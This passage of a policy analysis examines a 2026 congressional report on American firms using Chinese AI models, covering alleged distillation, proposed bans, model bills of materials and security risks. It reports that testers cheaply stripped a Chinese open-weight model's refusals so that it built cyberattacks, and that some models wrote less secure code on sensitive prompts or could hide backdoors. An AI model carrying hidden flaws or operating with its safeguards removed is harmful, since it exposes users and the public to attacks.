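Replacing Chinese models looks much easier than replacing Huawei equipment was, because it doesn't require physical work on radio masts. DoorDash thought it might need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The foreword mentions "months of work" but omits the second half of that answer. Three technology companies may also be unusually good at switching, and a hospital could find it much harder if its software supplier had gone out of business.

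### What the third finding rests on

Bot Mutiny traces the third finding to two sources. The first is a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies published no measurement of how much any Chinese model had improved, and the committees' finding has the same weakness unless the classified briefings contained better evidence.

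The chairmen also blamed the Chinese government directly, writing that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The agencies had accused six companies and judged only that the government was "likely" aware.

The second source is a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. These firms pay people to write or grade examples for models to learn from. The committees presented the figure as unconfirmed, and the chairmen want more scrutiny of the sales. If the figure is roughly right, it somewhat weakens the rest of the finding, because Chinese developers that spend so much on human work are evidently not getting everything they need from Claude.

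### The twelve recommendations

The committees sorted 12 recommendations into five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information, penalizing extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies.

Their strictest proposal on use would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies could get waivers in narrow circumstances. The ban would extend the Pentagon's rule on DeepSeek to every Chinese developer and every agency, and its infrastructure provision would cover some private companies for the first time. Commercial uses outside these categories, such as Airbnb's customer support, would presumably be unaffected.

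Only one group of recommendations, headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", targets the distillers. It takes up about a page, compared with about five for sharing threat information. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, did not include a penalty for distillers among the main recommendations, and neither did IANS or Bot Mutiny. The emphasis makes sense for an investigation of American users. A committee report cannot penalise anyone, so penalties would have to come from the Entity List, sanctions, prosecutors or a new law such as H.R. 8283.

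The committees also proposed a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot from the beginning. The main difficulty is how far back the list should go. A list of base models alone would show Composer 2's Chinese origin but omit the Chinese models whose answers were used to train an American model. Including every teacher model would make the list more complete but much longer, and developers often don't know which model wrote the text they collected from the web.

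A false list would also be hard to detect. An expert with both sets of weights can often tell that one model derives from another, but a customer who uses the product over the internet sees only its answers.

### The attempts at a general ban

Officials had considered restricting private use well before the February memo. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which draws on Axios, reports that the Commerce Department drafted rules as early as summer 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese open-source models. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules. Officials also discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, although a listing would not stop Americans from downloading their models.

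Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described the earlier plans as attempts at "de facto bans". Under one option, an executive order would make American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability for harm. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists others, including an emergency declaration under IEEPA, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and appearances before hostile congressional committees. It calls the idea of using export controls to restrict imports "puzzling".

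White House chief of staff Susie Wiles debated the options with Bessent and Lutnick for weeks. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected. In August the White House left open models out of its AI framework, which relies on voluntary cooperation with developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of a general ban.

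Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for a programmer with a copy on a private computer, and no agency could recall the copies already in circulation. But large companies would comply with a ban. Airbnb's lawyers would not let it run 80,000 conversations a day on an illegal model, and cloud providers would stop offering one. A ban could therefore end most commercial use while barely affecting individuals, researchers or criminals.

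### The case for using them

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has been the most prominent defender of Chinese models. Fedasiuk reported that Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use them when they are cheaper than American ones. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes him telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". The investor Bill Gurley argued in *The Washington Post* that treating open models as a danger that needs a licence goes against free-market principles. Many American software developers who rely on the models agree, and warn about the consequences of losing them.

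Huang's company sells the chips that run open models, so he benefits whichever country they come from. Gurley's point about competition is a good one, because a company that can run Qwen itself has an alternative when OpenAI or Anthropic raises its prices, even if it never switches. The chairmen conceded much of this in their July letter to DoorDash, recognising that Chinese models can offer "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Chinese commentators also made the argument about cost and called the inquiry politically driven (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

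Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said that companies looking for a lower initial price will "as always, ignore security and safety issues". Some of the risk falls on people outside those companies. If a Chinese model writes insecure code for a payments company, the company's customers may lose money even though the model's lower price saved them nothing.

### Unsafe models and wrongly made ones

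Critics of Chinese models often put the security risks and the alleged theft into one argument. The two are independent: a model built entirely from honest work could contain a backdoor, and a model built from stolen answers could be perfectly safe to run. Limits on American use would also help with some complaints much more than others:

| Complaint | Does it depend on distillation? | Would limiting American use help? |
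|---|---|---|
| User data goes to China | No | Yes for a Chinese app, very little for a model on American servers |
| The model has hidden flaws or biases | No | Yes |
| Hackers use the model | Only if distillation made it more capable | Hardly, since they can download it anyway |
| Companies come to depend on China | No | Yes, if they have an alternative |
| The developer copied American models | Yes | Slightly, by costing the developer customers |

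The committees accepted that user data is much less likely to reach China directly when a company runs the model on American servers. Hidden flaws are a better reason for caution. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This could be an accidental effect of censorship training, but a bank using the code would be just as exposed as if the flaws were deliberate. Testing helps only so far. In a War on the Rocks article arguing that hosts of open-weight models should be liable, the writer admitted that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor.

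The evidence on hacking is the most alarming but gives the least support to a limit on use. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The chairmen also cited attacks on South Korean banks in which the hacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Banning companies such as DoorDash from using Chinese models would not have protected those banks or American ones.

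The committees found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and noted that American companies used some of the same model families. That overlap is weak evidence of risk to those companies, because anyone, including a military, can download an open-weight model.

A ban on use would be a poor way to punish a developer for copying American models. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing, so Alibaba would lose no direct revenue if Airbnb stopped using Qwen, though it would lose a well-known user and perhaps some future customers. Airbnb may also have started with a version of Qwen that predates the reported copying. It was already relying on Qwen in October 2025. The security agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, and the huge campaign that Anthropic measured ran from May to July 2026.

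A rule against improperly distilled models would have to identify particular versions and the evidence against each. It would not cover Chinese developers that no one has accused, and to be consistent, it would also have to cover xAI, which distilled OpenAI's models. The chairmen instead want to keep all Chinese-developed models out of sensitive work, which makes sense only on security grounds. Fedasiuk thinks the administration has been right to separate its support for open-source software from its efforts to punish covert extraction.

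### American open-weight models

The chairmen and many of their critics agree that the United States needs better open-weight models of its own. The committees listed this recommendation first, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says they examined whether American strategy spares companies a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Montgomery thought the report mattered mainly because it drew attention to America's failure to compete seriously in that market. The Pentagon may become a customer. An amendment to the 2027 defence bill, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, would require it to brief Congress on its use of open-weight models and its plans to adopt more.

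A good open-weight American model would let Airbnb move off Qwen without the need for a ban, and would reduce the worry about dependence on Chinese models. But hackers could strip its safeguards as easily as they can strip those of a Chinese model. Chinese developers would also gain another strong model to distil, without needing false accounts.

Money is the larger obstacle. The chairmen say Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing power. An American company would have to match their prices while giving away a product that might take customers from its own paid models. It would probably need public money or a sponsor that profits in some other way, as Nvidia does from selling chips. Nvidia has its own Nemotron models, but they learned largely from Chinese ones. If Congress excluded every model with Chinese ancestry from government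 work, it would also exclude some of the American alternatives.
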